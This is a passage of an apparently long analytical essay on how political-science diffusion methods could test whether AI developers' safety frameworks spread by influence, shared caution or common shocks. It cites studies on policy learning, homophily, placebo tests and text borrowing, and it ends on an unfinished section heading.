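Suppose Alder's cost is 1, Birch's is 2.4 and Cedar's is 3. If each learns only from itself, Alder and Birch both publish in the first year and Cedar never does. Two companies have adopted together although neither knew what the other was doing. If they can watch one another, Birch does better by waiting, because it avoids an expected loss of 0.4 in the first year and still finds out from Alder whether the reports work. Birch and Cedar both publish in the second year if the reports work, and neither does otherwise. Learning from others therefore delays Birch and can lead Cedar to publish when it would not have done so alone.

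Real organizations can adopt in more than two periods, and their circumstances change. If the cost of publishing falls steadily, companies that learn only from themselves will start at different times, with similar companies starting close together. Clouser McCann (2014), in *Innovation Choices and Diffusion Patterns*, lists the patterns that Volden and colleagues showed could arise this way, including leaders and laggards, S-shaped adoption curves, and clusters of adoptions among neighboring or similar states. Political scientists had read all of these as signs of diffusion.

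Clouser McCann also describes four patterns that should appear only if governments learn from one another. Governments should be more likely to adopt a policy that has succeeded elsewhere. Ideologically moderate governments should respond most to that success, since those at the extremes care less about whether a policy works. A government with a middling chance of adopting should become more likely to do so the longer similar governments keep the policy. Governments that abandon a policy should cluster by similarity rather than simply in time.

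Most of these tests need a measure of success, which scaling frameworks lack. The frameworks are meant to prevent rare and severe harms, so a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that a framework prevented one. Researchers can more easily record whether companies keep or drop a practice.

### What reversals could reveal

Adam (2016), in *Simulating policy diffusion through learning*, compared the two kinds of learning in a simulation of 49 states on a square grid, each with up to eight neighbors. Every state began with the worse of two policies and could switch at each of ten steps. Independent learners judged the policies by their own results, while social learners relied mainly on their neighbors' results. For each kind of learner, Adam ran the simulation 100 times with accurate information about how well the policies worked and 100 times with random errors in that information.

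Independent and social learners were easy to tell apart when their information was accurate. About 20 percent of independent learners ended with the better policy, compared with over 90 percent of social learners. Errors in the information narrowed this gap. Adam then took one run with each type of learner and tested whether a state was more likely to have the better policy when more of its neighbors had it.

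| Type of learner | Neighbor coefficient, accurate information | Neighbor coefficient, information with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.63 (not significant) | 2.22 (significant) |
| Social | 5.61 (significant) | 2.81 (significant) |

The coefficient of 2.22 is a false positive. It implies that a state had about nine times the odds of holding the better policy if all its neighbors held it than if none did, although neighbors had no influence on any state in that run. Adam's explanation is that clusters are almost unavoidable when most members of a small group adopt a policy within a short time. Scaling frameworks nearly meet this condition, since twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories published one and seven of the twelve did so in about a month.

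The test probably contributed to the error. Like Berry and Berry's lottery model, it had no term for time, so the neighbor coefficient could reflect the better policy's general spread. Adam accepts that other models might have given the right answer. One run of each kind is also too few to show how often the false positive would occur.

Adam proposes looking at reversals instead. Among independent learners with accurate information, none of the 4,900 simulated histories included more than one change of policy. When the information contained errors, four did. Among social learners, over 12 percent of histories had more than one change when information was accurate. When it contained errors, about 32 percent had two changes and 31 percent had three. A state that learns alone tries the better policy, sees that it works and keeps it, but one that watches its neighbors keeps seeing results that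 look better than its own. Each switch it makes also gives the neighbors something new to react to.

A lack of reversals would not be evidence against diffusion. Adam notes that state lotteries spread partly through other states' decisions without states switching back and forth. Frequent reversals are also weaker evidence of diffusion than they appear in the simulation, which had no outside shocks. The average quality of each policy never changed, so a state acting alone had almost no reason to go back. Adam's real-world example is Germany, where Angela Merkel's government extended the use of nuclear power and then suspended the extension after the 2011 disaster in Japan. Adam treats this as learning from events elsewhere, but every government with nuclear plants saw the same disaster at the same time, so several could have reversed course without watching one another.

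To apply the idea to AI developers, an analyst would need to know when each company adopted, dropped or restored each commitment. The date of a company's first framework is not enough, because companies usually revise these documents without withdrawing them. Comparing successive versions could supply much of the missing information. The analyst would also need to know when a company changed its chief executive or owner, because Adam's argument applies only while the same people are in charge. A dated list of shocks would then help to identify reversals with an outside cause.

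Anthropic's dropped pause commitment would already count as a reversal, but a company can give up a practice because of its own experience with it. Adam's reasoning implies that restoring the practice later would be more revealing, because a company already disappointed by it would need evidence from elsewhere to try again.

### Companies that watch each other because they are alike

The companies most likely to influence one another tend to be alike in other ways. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and both companies, like Google DeepMind, set out to build very powerful AI while warning that it could be dangerous. All three might have written similar policies within a few months of one another even if none had read the others'.

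In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) explain why this problem is so hard to solve. They imagine parents asking their son Ian whether he would jump off a bridge if his friend Joey did. Ian might say yes because Joey inspires him, because a shared love of thrills made them friends (an example of *homophily*, the tendency of similar people to form ties), or because the bridge is collapsing. Only in the first case would holding Joey back also tend to keep Ian from jumping. Someone who only saw the two boys jump could not tell which case it was.

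Similarity between companies can look like influence. Suppose 100 pairs of companies have close ties, and that both companies are cautious in 50 pairs and neither is in the other 50. One company in each pair decides this year whether to publish failure reports, and the other decides next year. Each cautious company has an 80 percent chance of publishing and each of the others has a 20 percent chance, whatever its partner does.

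| | Partner published | Partner did not publish |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious companies that publish | 32 of 40 | 8 of 10 |
| Other companies that publish | 2 of 10 | 8 of 40 |
| All companies that publish | 34 of 50 (68%) | 16 of 50 (32%) |

Companies are more than twice as likely to publish if their partners published, even though no company influenced another. This happens because partners tend to be similarly cautious, and cautious companies are more likely to publish. The difference disappears when an analyst compares equally cautious companies, since cautious companies publish 80 percent of the time whether or not their partners do. But an analyst who cannot observe caution cannot distinguish this history from one with real influence. Shalizi and Thomas prove more generally that if hidden traits affect both who is tied to whom and how they behave, observational data cannot separate influence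 from similarity without further assumptions.

A stronger statistical link in one direction does not prove influence. Some researchers had hoped to detect influence using one-way friendships, in which Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian. Influence should then run mainly from Joey to Ian, so they looked for a stronger link in that direction. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 400 people with such friendships and no influence, and in about 77 percent of 5,000 runs the link was still stronger in the direction that influence would have taken. The same caution applies to the argument that Anthropic must be the leader because other developers' policies track Anthropic's more closely than Anthropic's track theirs.

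Influence can also be mistaken for the effect of a trait. In another simulation, people copied random neighbors' choices, and their traits had no effect on what they chose. Because similar people were neighbors, the choices still became associated with the traits, and the association changed sign as the copying continued. If American developers mostly copied one another, being American could appear to cause adoption, and an analyst who controlled for nationality might remove some of the influence under study.

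The analyst can solve this problem by measuring either all the traits that affect adoption or all those that affect who is tied to whom. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) warns that this is rarely possible in large social networks, because collecting such detailed data is expensive. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study that matched users of an online service on 46 characteristics but could still have missed a trait that mattered. An analyst could learn a great deal about each of twenty AI developers, but a model with only twelve adoptions could not control for more than one or two traits at a time.

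Another approach, developed by Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2012) in *Statistical Tests for Contagion in Observational Social Network Studies*, puts a lower limit on the strength of influence that holds whatever hidden traits people have. If the limit is above zero, similarity cannot be the whole explanation. Shalizi and Thomas also suggest dividing a network into tightly connected groups and comparing people within them, since members of a group are likely to share hidden traits. They expect this to reduce the confusion between similarity and influence, but in most cases not to remove it. Researchers can also look for companies that resemble the leader's followers but that the leader could not have influenced.

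For scaling frameworks, the trait that most needs measuring is how seriously each company's leaders took catastrophic risk before September 2023. Some evidence comes from May 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a one-sentence public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. These were also the first three companies to publish frameworks. Their leaders' shared concern could explain why they moved before the others, with or without Anthropic's example. Because all three signed, comparing them can't separate the effect of that concern from the effect of Anthropic's example.

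## Tests that separate influence from coincidence

Researchers can't observe what would have happened in the autumn of 2023 if executives at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had been less worried. But worry, summits and influence should leave somewhat different patterns in the record, and researchers have several ways to look for them. Some of these methods use a *placebo*, a false cause or outcome for which the true effect should be zero, like the dummy pill in a drug trial.

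| Test | Data it needs | Result that favors influence | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential exposure | Each company's closeness to the leader before the leader moved | Closer companies speed up more | Closeness makes no difference |
| Placebo dates and leaders | All adoption dates, over a long period | The real date or leader stands out | Many false ones do as well |
| Placebo practices and outcomes | Dates for something the leader could not have influenced | Only the leader's practice speeds up | The unrelated practice speeds up as much |
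| Pooled practices | Dates for many practices with different leaders | Companies repeatedly follow the same sources | The pattern fails in new practices |
| Textual borrowing | Dated versions of every document | Later texts repeat the leader's distinctive wording | Later texts are closer to another source |

### Differential exposure

If companies follow a leader, those closest to it should usually respond most. A leader indicator alone cancels out of the model, but one that works through exposure does not:

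log(h / (1 − h)) = α(t) + βE + δ(E × L(t))

As before, E marks the companies close to the leader, and L(t) marks the months after the leader's move. The coefficient β is the difference between close and distant companies before the move, and δ is how much that difference changes afterwards.

Suppose distant companies' monthly hazard doubles after the leader's move, from 0.5 to 1 percent, while close companies' hazard quadruples, from 1 to 4 percent. The baseline captures the doubling that both groups share, and β accounts for close companies already being twice as likely to adopt before the move. The further doubling among close companies is the evidence for influence.

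Analysts could measure how close two companies are by the share of customers they have in common, the number of employees who have worked at both, or their common investors. They should use figures from before the leader's move, because the move can change how close companies are. For example, a company that admired Anthropic's policy might have hired Anthropic's staff afterwards.

When several rivals have already adopted a practice, the analyst also has to choose whether to measure a company's exposure by their number or their share. *Exposure Hazard and Survival Analysis of Diffusion on Social Networks* describes the usual measure as the share of a person's contacts who have already adopted. By this measure, a company with one adopter among two rivals has the same exposure as a company with five among ten. Using a share implies that rivals without the practice make a company less likely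 to adopt it, while using a count implies that they have no effect.

For scaling frameworks, one measure that predates Anthropic's adoption is the White House list of July 2023, which included Anthropic and six other companies. If each of the nineteen remaining signatories had been equally likely to adopt next, the chance that both followers before Seoul would be among those six was 6/19 × 5/18, or about 9 percent. This is weak evidence of influence, especially because governments were giving those six extra attention.

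An analyst could compare companies within the six, which governments treated more alike. Suppose OpenAI and Google were Anthropic's closest rivals. If the six had followed in random order, the chance that those two would come first was one in fifteen. But this figure means little if the analyst chose them as the closest rivals after seeing the dates. OpenAI and Google also published model cards in 2019, before Anthropic existed, so they may simply be quick to publish such documents.

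The test can also miss real influence. If every developer read Anthropic's policy and found it equally persuasive, δ would be zero even though Anthropic had influenced them all.

### Placebo dates and leaders

Suppose a company called Alder publishes its first failure report in month six. Over twelve months, the numbers of other companies publishing their first reports are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2 and 1. Adoptions seem to rise after Alder's report. To see how unusual the rise is, the analyst pretends that Alder published in each of the other months and compares adoptions in the two months before with adoptions in the two months after.

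| Supposed month of Alder's report | Adoptions in the two months before | Adoptions in the two months after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| **6 (real)** | **1** | **5** | **+4** |
| 7 | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| 9 | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The real month has the largest rise. But if Alder's date had nothing to do with the others, and all eight months were equally likely, the real one would still come first one time in eight. An analyst would need at least twenty possible dates to reduce that chance to 5 percent. Even then, the test could not rule out a shock, because a scandal in month six would produce the same table.

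The test also works badly when the leader adopted first, because by definition no company adopted in the months before. The result depends on the length of the window. No company published a framework in the two months after Anthropic's, while seven did in the two months after January 2025. A two-month window would miss companies that needed half a year to write a policy.

A longer window creates a different problem, which appears when the analyst treats other companies as the leader. The table shows, for each supposed leader, how many companies published their first framework in the nine calendar months after the month in which the leader published its own. Magic's framework is placed in July 2024, and Amazon's and Nvidia's are placed in February 2025.

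| Supposed leader | First frameworks in the next nine months |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 9 |
| Naver | 8 |
| Magic | 7 |
| Anthropic | 3 |
| OpenAI | 3 |
| Each of the seven companies that published in February 2025 | 0 |

Naver scores much higher than Anthropic on this measure of influence because it published eight months before the Paris deadline. It is hard to believe that Naver's framework prompted Meta, Microsoft and Amazon to write theirs. The placebo leaders' scores show that the count mostly measures how close each company's date was to the deadline, so Anthropic's low score is not good evidence against its influence either.

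Shuffling exposure instead of dates avoids much of this trouble. Suppose six companies publish 2, 3, 5, 8, 9 and 12 months after Alder, and Alder's three rivals took 2, 3 and 8 months, a total of 13. The analyst keeps the dates fixed and tries every way of labeling three of the six companies as rivals. Of the 20 ways, only the real one and the one with 2, 3 and 5 months give a total of 13 or less. If rivalry made no difference, the rivals' total would be this low 10 percent of the time. A deadline that moved all six companies equally would not affect the result, but a shock that fell mainly on the rivals would still affect it.

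### Placebo practices and outcomes

Anthropic's scaling framework should not make other companies publish reports on unrelated topics such as their energy use. If energy reports sped up as much as scaling frameworks did after Anthropic published its own, the more likely cause would be something that made companies disclose more of everything, such as pressure from governments or investors.

The unrelated practice is hard to choose because it has to respond to the same shocks as frameworks but not to the leader. If it doesn't respond to those shocks, it will stay flat whatever caused the rise in frameworks, and the test will seem to favor influence. System cards would react to many of the same shocks, but a company that wrote a framework because of Anthropic might well start publishing better system cards too. Energy reports are less likely to respond to the leader, but a summit on catastrophic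 risk would probably not affect them.

*Identification of Causal Diffusion Effects Under Structural Stationarity* (Egami, 2018) uses the same outcome at an earlier time, so it doesn't require finding an unrelated practice. It examines physical attacks on refugees in 402 German counties, month by month in 2015 and 2016. Attacks clustered in space, and earlier research had concluded that they spread from county to county. But neighboring counties also share newspapers and have similar economic conditions and numbers of refugees, which could explain the clustering.

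Egami's main model predicts whether a county has an attack next month from the share of its neighbors with attacks this month. The placebo model replaces next month's outcome with this month's. If the months are short enough, attacks in neighboring counties this month cannot have caused attacks in the county in the same month. Any link that remains after controlling for other causes is therefore a sign that the controls leave out something the counties share.

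This reasoning requires an assumption that Egami calls *structural stationarity*. The causal links between variables must stay the same over time, although their strength can change. If unemployment makes attacks more likely in neighboring counties in March, it must still affect attacks there in April, even if only half as strongly. Otherwise, a common cause could be absent in the placebo month but present in the month being studied, and the test would miss it. Egami proves that, under this assumption, the controls are sufficient exactly when the same-month link disappears. The placebo model needs the main model's controls plus earlier values of those controls and of the neighbors' attacks, but without anything that this month's attacks could have changed.

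Egami compared a county where 27 percent of neighboring counties had attacks, the average in Saxony, with one where none did. With few controls, neighbors' attacks seemed to raise the chance of an attack by about 5 percentage points. Adding a fixed effect for each state and many local characteristics reduced this to about 2 points, but the placebo test still detected bias. The test stopped detecting bias only after Egami also added a flexible time trend, and the estimate was then below 1 point and not distinguishable from zero.

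Researchers often cannot find controls that pass the placebo test. Egami's alternative is to subtract the placebo estimate from the main one, since the placebo estimate is taken to measure the bias. This requires a stronger assumption than structural stationarity. The missing cause must have the same effect in both months, and the difference in how common it is between the groups must also be the same. In the German data, the corrected estimates were similar whichever controls Egami used.

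An interaction model then showed an effect that the average had hidden. In East German counties where more than about 9 percent of pupils left school without a diploma, attacks in neighboring counties raised the risk by about 6 percentage points, compared with an average risk of 26 percent. In the other counties, the effect was close to zero. A weak average effect among AI developers could likewise hide a strong effect on a few companies.

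The method is a poor fit for scaling frameworks. Many frameworks appeared in February 2025, and that kind of same-month link suggests a common cause. The analyst would have to control for the Paris deadline, but the promise behind it was first made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. This violates structural stationarity, the assumption that the causal structure stays the same over time. Egami notes that researchers who know when the structure changed can analyze the periods before and after it separately, but for frameworks the period before the Seoul summit would include only two followers.

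### Pooling several practices

If an analyst studies only frameworks, Anthropic's move happens once, and anything else that changed in late 2023 competes with it as an explanation. Other practices had other leaders. Depending on the coding rule, Meta or OpenAI came first with system cards, and Microsoft, DeepMind or OpenAI with red-teaming. A *pooled* model stacks the rows for all the practices in one table:

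log(h / (1 − h)) = aₚ + α(t) + γLₚ(t)

The term aₚ gives each practice p its own general level of adoption, and Lₚ(t) becomes 1 once that practice's leader has adopted it. In April 2023, OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-4 but no company had a scaling framework, so L was 1 for system cards and 0 for frameworks in the same month. A separate term for each month therefore no longer absorbs the leader's effect.

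Suppose that after Alder publishes a failure report, other companies' hazard of publishing one triples, from 2 to 6 percent. Over the same months, their hazard of publishing a shutdown plan doubles, from 1 to 2 percent, even though the leader in that practice has not yet published one. In the model, the doubling counts as an effect of the calendar period, and the remaining factor of 1.5 counts as Alder's influence.

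This works only if shocks raise the hazards of all practices in the same proportion. The Seoul promise was about frameworks, so the model could attribute its effect to a leader. Pooling also doesn't remove the first-mover problem if every leader is the first adopter of its practice. Following one company across practices helps. OpenAI was early with system cards but second with frameworks, so Anthropic's framework counts as an adoption that came before OpenAI's.

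Practices may also respond differently to the same cause. *Modeling Heterogeneity in Pooled Event History Analysis* (Kreitzer and Boehmke, 2021) compared ways to model these differences, using 29 anti-abortion policies as an example. Models that let each variable's effect vary by policy gave the best estimates.

Pooling cases can overturn conclusions drawn from single ones. Connor and Clauset (2018), in *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law*, studied 170 state policies, of which 81 became national. Using 40 facts about each policy and its first adopters, their models predicted the outcome correctly about 57 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for guessing that every policy would fail. Many studies had suggested that a policy is more likely to become national if it starts in a rich, urban or famously innovative state. Federal adoption is not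 the same as adoption by other states, but the result is a reason to doubt that a prominent first adopter guarantees a practice's success.

### Inferring who follows whom

With data on enough practices, researchers can infer the leaders from the adoption dates instead of naming them in advance. *Persistent Policy Pathways* (Desmarais, Harden and Boehmke, 2015) did this for the American states by applying an algorithm called NetInf to 187 policies.

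NetInf starts with the dates on which states adopted each policy. It treats each policy's spread as a family tree in which every later adopter descends from one earlier adopter. A single policy allows a huge number of trees, because any earlier adopter could be the parent. NetInf therefore searches for a limited set of ties, such as "Oregon follows California", that can build plausible trees for many policies at once. It favors ties along which policies spread quickly. In a 2014 draft that describes the procedure in detail, Desmarais and colleagues chose 300 ties and an average delay of two years. To avoid using an adoption to predict itself, they built each year's network only from adoptions in the previous 35 years.

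A state can rank highly in the network without being fast. Florida was the first adopter less often than New York or California, but many of the policies it started never reached either of them, so their example could not explain why other states adopted those policies. Only 10 to 20 percent of the ties joined states that shared a border. Desmarais and colleagues checked the network against newspaper stories that described a law as "modeled after" another state's, and found that states with more such stories also had more followers in the network, a correlation of 0.70. They also added the number of a state's sources that already had a lottery to Berry and Berry's model of lottery adoption, which improved its fit. Going from no such sources to seven raised the yearly chance of adoption by 24 percentage points on average.

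NetInf's main weakness is that it uses only the states' adoption dates. When Desmarais and colleagues simulated states that adopted policies purely because of their own characteristics, the algorithm still inferred ties that matched those characteristics. It could similarly mistake two cautious companies that always adopt early, one slightly before the other, for a leader and a follower.

It also needs a lot of data. Each yearly network was estimated from about 120 policies and 1,900 adoptions, or roughly six adoptions for each of the 300 ties. Boehmke, Brockway and colleagues have since assembled 728 state policies for this kind of work in *SPID*. Twenty AI developers could have 380 ties, since each could follow any of the other nineteen. Even if all twenty had adopted frameworks, system cards and red-teaming, there would be only 60 adoptions in three sequences.

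Mathematical results indicate roughly how many sequences would be enough. *Inferring Graphs from Cascades* (2015) presents a method that needs a number of sequences proportional to s log m, where m is the number of organizations and s is the largest number of sources any of them has. *Estimating Diffusion Network Structures* (2014) proves a guarantee for another model, in which the number needed grows with the square of s. For twenty companies with up to three sources each, the first expression is about 9 and the second, for the whole network, is about 54. Both must be multiplied by constants that depend on the process, so neither is a precise requirement, but three sequences are very few by either standard.

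### Textual borrowing

Two companies are unlikely to write the same unusual sentence independently, so shared wording is evidence of contact, direct or through a common source. Matching dates are weaker evidence because two companies can choose the same month by coincidence. Shared mistakes are especially useful evidence. A governor of Missouri vetoed a bill because it cited the wrong federal statute, and *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Hansen, Jansa and Gray, 2018) reports that the legislators had copied the error from an interest group's model bill.

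Hansen and colleagues measured copying in nearly 400 bills on 12 policies. They used *cosine similarity*, which compares how often two documents use each word and ignores word order. A score of 0 means the documents have no words in common, and 1 means they use the same words in the same proportions. Legislatures with fewer resources copied more from earlier adopters. They treated whether a legislature adopts a policy and how much it copies as separate steps with different causes. A legislature may first decide it wants a law and only then look for one to copy.

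Word order matters when looking for copied passages. Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, searched about 500,000 state bills with a method that biologists developed to compare genetic sequences. It finds the best-matching passages in two texts by adding points for matching words and subtracting points for mismatches and gaps, so small edits don't hide a long copied passage. Comparing every pair of bills would have taken too long, so they compared each bill with the 500 most similar ones.

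All bills contain stock phrases, such as "be it enacted by", which would make unrelated laws look copied. Linder and colleagues therefore gave less weight to matches made of words that were common across matches. They then checked whether states shared more text when NetInf had inferred a tie between them from adoption dates. Tied states shared about 46 percent more text, after adjusting for how many years of bills each state had. To see whether chance could explain this, they shuffled the states 5,000 times. Shuffling whole states instead of pairs preserves the dependence among pairs that share a state. Fewer than 1 percent of the shuffles produced a link this strong.

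Comparing texts can also reveal a source missing from the list of adopters. Garrett and Jansa, writing for LSE (2015), compared state laws on two issues with interest groups' model bills and found that legislators tended to start from the model bills rather than from other states' laws. METR could have been such a source for scaling frameworks. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), it published its own proposal for responsible scaling policies later in the same month as Anthropic's. Later frameworks that resemble Anthropic's might be closer still to METR's text.

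OpenAI's framework and Microsoft's, which first appeared fourteen months later, illustrate such a comparison. In the versions that METR compared, both have a "Critical" level for biological and chemical risk, which covers a model that would help an expert "to develop a highly dangerous novel threat". If each matching word adds two points and each gap subtracts one, those seven words score 14. If "expert" and "expert's" count as the same word, the match can extend back to "an expert", which adds four points and subtracts one for the extra word "ability" in Microsoft's version, giving 17.

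The two levels differ in scope. OpenAI's also covers a model that can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human help, while Microsoft's covers one that makes known weapons much easier for unskilled people to build. The distinction between experts with new threats and novices with known ones is also common, and Magic's policy makes it in different words. The seven-word phrase is therefore better evidence of influence than the distinction itself.

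The shared phrase doesn't show which company borrowed from the other. OpenAI's passage comes from the second version of its framework, which came out after Microsoft's first, so an analyst would have to find the phrase in OpenAI's 2023 original before concluding that Microsoft took it from there. New laws will make it harder to infer borrowing from similar wording. California requires large developers to describe how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and companies that follow the statute closely may write similar sentences without reading one another's policies.

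Even if Microsoft clearly copied OpenAI, we would know little about why it published. The two companies have a joint review board, so contact between them is unsurprising, and Microsoft might have used OpenAI's wording to keep a promise it made in Seoul and would have kept anyway.

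## Learning and emulation

If other developers did follow Anthropic, some might have concluded that scaling frameworks work, while others might have wanted to look as responsible as Anthropic. The first group would have a reason to drop a framework that fails, but the second would have a reason to keep it for as long as Anthropic does, whether or not it makes anyone safer.

*Learning* means adopting a practice because others' experience shows that it works. *Emulation*, also called imitation, means adopting it to resemble another actor, whatever the practice achieves. According to *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008), a follower who learns focuses on the action, while one who imitates focuses on the actor. For example, a child who avoids a hot stove after seeing someone burned by it is learning, while a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother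 did is imitating.

### Copying a rival whose judgment you trust

Suppose Birch starts publishing failure reports soon after Alder does, before anyone knows whether the reports help, because Birch's managers trust the judgment of Alder's engineers. Birch's reason is closer to learning than to emulation, because it treats Alder's decision as evidence about the reports and has no wish to resemble Alder. The case can still look like emulation, because Birch is paying attention to who made the decision and has not seen any results.

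Adoption dates would not reveal that Birch is learning rather than emulating, because Birch follows an admired company quickly, as an emulator would. Birch's later behavior is more informative. If Alder's reports turn out to be useless, Birch should stop publishing its own even if Alder continues. Birch should also ignore Alder on subjects where Alder has no special knowledge.

Another clue is whose decisions influence others most. In *Transnational diffusion*, Gilardi (2012) reports Jensen and Lindstädt's finding that wealthy countries were more likely to cut corporate taxes after left-wing governments abroad had done so. A left-wing government's tax cut is more persuasive evidence that cutting works, because people expect right-wing governments to cut taxes on principle.

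By the same reasoning, a developer that treated its rivals' decisions as evidence should have given little weight to Anthropic's framework, since Anthropic was already known for worrying about catastrophic risk. It should have given more weight to a framework from a less worried company. A developer that wanted a reputation for safety would have had more reason to copy Anthropic. The publication dates don't show which happened, because most of the companies outside the original three published around the Paris deadline.

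### Antismoking laws in 675 cities

Shipan and Volden tried to measure learning and imitation separately, along with competition and coercion. They studied the 675 American cities that had at least 50,000 residents in 2000, and recorded when each first restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and young people's access to cigarettes. Their data cover 1975 to 2000, with one row per city, year and type of law. There are about 34,000 rows, of which 1.5 percent are adoptions.

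The model is a logit with a term for each year. It controls for each city's population, income, education and form of government, and for conditions in its state, such as the smoking rate and the share of lobbyists who work for the tobacco industry. Each mechanism has its own measure:

- Learning: the share of the state's population living in cities that already have the law.
- Competition: the combined population of cities within ten miles that lack the law, divided by the city's own population. Restaurant owners might fear losing smokers to those cities.
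- Imitation: whether the nearest larger city in the state already has the law. For Oakland, that city is San Francisco.
- Coercion: whether the state has a similar law, and whether state law forbids or limits local ones.

The table shows how much the odds of adoption change with each mechanism, first in separate models and then in one model with all four.

| Change in a city's situation | Each mechanism alone | All four together |
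|---|---|---|
| Ten percentage points more of the state's population covered (learning) | +49% | +38% |
| One standard deviation more people nearby without the law (competition) | −33% | −26% |
| Nearest larger city has the law (imitation) | about +200% | +58% |
| State has a similar law (coercion) | −26% | −29% |
| State forbids or limits local laws (coercion) | −94% | −94% |

All of these effects are statistically significant. The estimated effect of imitation shrank most when the model included the other measures, mainly because of the learning measure. An analyst who tested only whether cities followed a larger neighbor would have greatly overestimated imitation. Researchers who test only whether developers followed Anthropic could make the same mistake.

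The rest may not all be imitation either. Officials in Oakland can watch San Francisco's restaurants more easily than San Diego's, so the nearest larger city may also be the best place to learn from. Shipan and Volden reply mainly that imitation and learning differ in timing. An imitator does not need to wait for results, so it should respond quickly or not at all, while evidence that a law works stays useful for years.

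To test this, Shipan and Volden replaced each measure with its value two years earlier, so that a larger neighbor's law counted only after a delay. The imitation coefficient fell by almost half, from 0.456 to 0.243, while the learning and competition coefficients each fell by less than a quarter. Imitation faded fastest, as they had predicted, but the size of the drop is uncertain because the two imitation estimates have standard errors of 0.155 and 0.175. They also point out that some learning is quick, since officials who want to know only how to get a law passed can find out as soon as another city passes one.

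The mechanisms also worked differently in large and small cities. For a city of 50,000, the odds of adoption were 59 percent higher if its nearest larger neighbor had the law. They were 34 percent higher for a city of 500,000, and the effect disappeared at a population of about 1.2 million. Large cities seemed to learn more. Each additional percentage point of the state's population covered by a law raised the odds by 4.7 percent in a city of 500,000, compared with 3.2 percent in a city of 50,000, though this difference is less certain. Competition mattered mainly to small cities, and coercion affected large and small cities about equally.

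Shipan and Volden attribute this to large cities' bigger and more professional governments, which can judge a policy for themselves. If AI developers behaved like cities, the small ones would copy the leaders most closely, but METR's comparison shows little sign of this. Microsoft's framework includes all nine elements, while those of Magic and Cohere, both much smaller companies, omit some that Anthropic's policy contains.

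### Why a count of adopters can stand in for learning

Shipan and Volden's learning measure tracks how widely a law has been tried, not whether it worked, because success is hard to measure city by city. They call it the "opportunity to learn", because officials cannot learn from a policy that nobody has tried, and can learn more when many places have tried it on many people.

The number of people covered by antismoking laws is a reasonable substitute for the strength of the evidence that the laws work, because each new adopter of a visibly successful policy adds favorable evidence. Cities rarely repealed these laws, and public health studies found that they could reduce smoking without hurting restaurants' business.

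The number of earlier adopters is a poor measure of learning when their results are bad or other companies can't see them. Suppose four of ten companies publish failure reports. Each of the other six has a 30 percent chance of following next year if the reports help, but a 2 percent chance if they do harm. The opportunity to learn is the same in both cases because four companies have tried the practice. An analyst who pooled a successful practice with a failed one could find that earlier adoptions made little difference, even though every company was learning from them.

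If nobody can tell whether a practice works but companies adopt it because others have, the coefficient on prior adoptions will be positive, and an analyst might mistake emulation for learning. Using a count of published scaling frameworks to measure learning carries this risk.

### Unemployment benefits and two kinds of results

Even when companies can see results, they may not respond alike. In the usual mathematical account of learning, a decision-maker combines an earlier belief with new evidence and gives more weight to whichever is more precise:

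new estimate = (m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

Here m is the gain the company expected beforehand, s is its uncertainty about that estimate, x is the gain it sees elsewhere, and e is the uncertainty in that evidence. Suppose Alder won 2 percent more customers after publishing its reports, with an uncertainty of one percentage point. Three other companies see this figure, and each will publish if it expects a gain of more than 1 percent.

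| Company | Expected gain before | Uncertainty before | Expected gain after | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | −4% | 1 point | −1% | Still does not publish |
| Cedar | 0% | 4 points | 1.9% | Changes its mind and publishes |
| Dogwood | 4% | 1 point | 3% | Publishes, as it would have anyway |

All three companies learned from Alder, but what they learned changed only Cedar's decision. Averaging the effect across companies can therefore make learning look weak or absent.

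Gilardi found such a pattern in unemployment benefits in 18 wealthy countries. The study measured what happened in countries that had cut benefits, rather than counting earlier adopters. It tracked the change in the unemployment rate over an electoral term and the change in the vote for the head of government's party. Voters mostly opposed such cuts. In a 1996 survey of 13 wealthy countries, an average of only 22.5 percent wanted less spending on unemployment benefits.

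On average, neither unemployment nor election results after a cut had a detectable effect on whether other countries copied it. But left-wing and right-wing governments responded to different results. An entirely left-wing government was about 7 percentage points more likely to copy a cut if unemployment had fallen in the other country than if it had risen. An entirely right-wing government did not respond detectably to unemployment, but was about 4 percentage points more likely to copy a cut if the governing party there had done well in elections than if it had done badly. Right-wing governments may already have believed that cuts reduce unemployment and needed to know only whether voters would punish them.

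This is better evidence of learning than a count of adopters, because a government that only wanted to resemble another would have less reason to care about the other's results. But Gilardi could not measure what governments believed beforehand and assumed that their beliefs followed party lines. When the study counted only cuts above 0.75 points in the share of lost wages that benefits replace, the right's different response to election results remained statistically significant, but the left's different response to unemployment did not.

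Governments can learn from the fall in unemployment even if the cuts did not cause it, since people can draw the wrong lesson. Chile privatized its pensions in 1981, and its savings then rose dramatically. Other Latin American governments quickly judged the reform a success, and many adopted similar ones, although the rise in savings turned out to have mainly other causes. Gilardi takes this case from the political scientist Kurt Weyland, who argues that policymakers give too much weight to vivid examples and early results. Learning can therefore be fast as well as mistaken, so a short delay does not rule it out if some results were already visible.

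Gilardi's approach could also help in a study of a single leader. If every developer responds equally to the leader, the model's monthly terms absorb the leader's effect. But if worried developers respond to evidence about safety and others to evidence about cost, the difference between their responses can still be estimated.

### Early and late adopters

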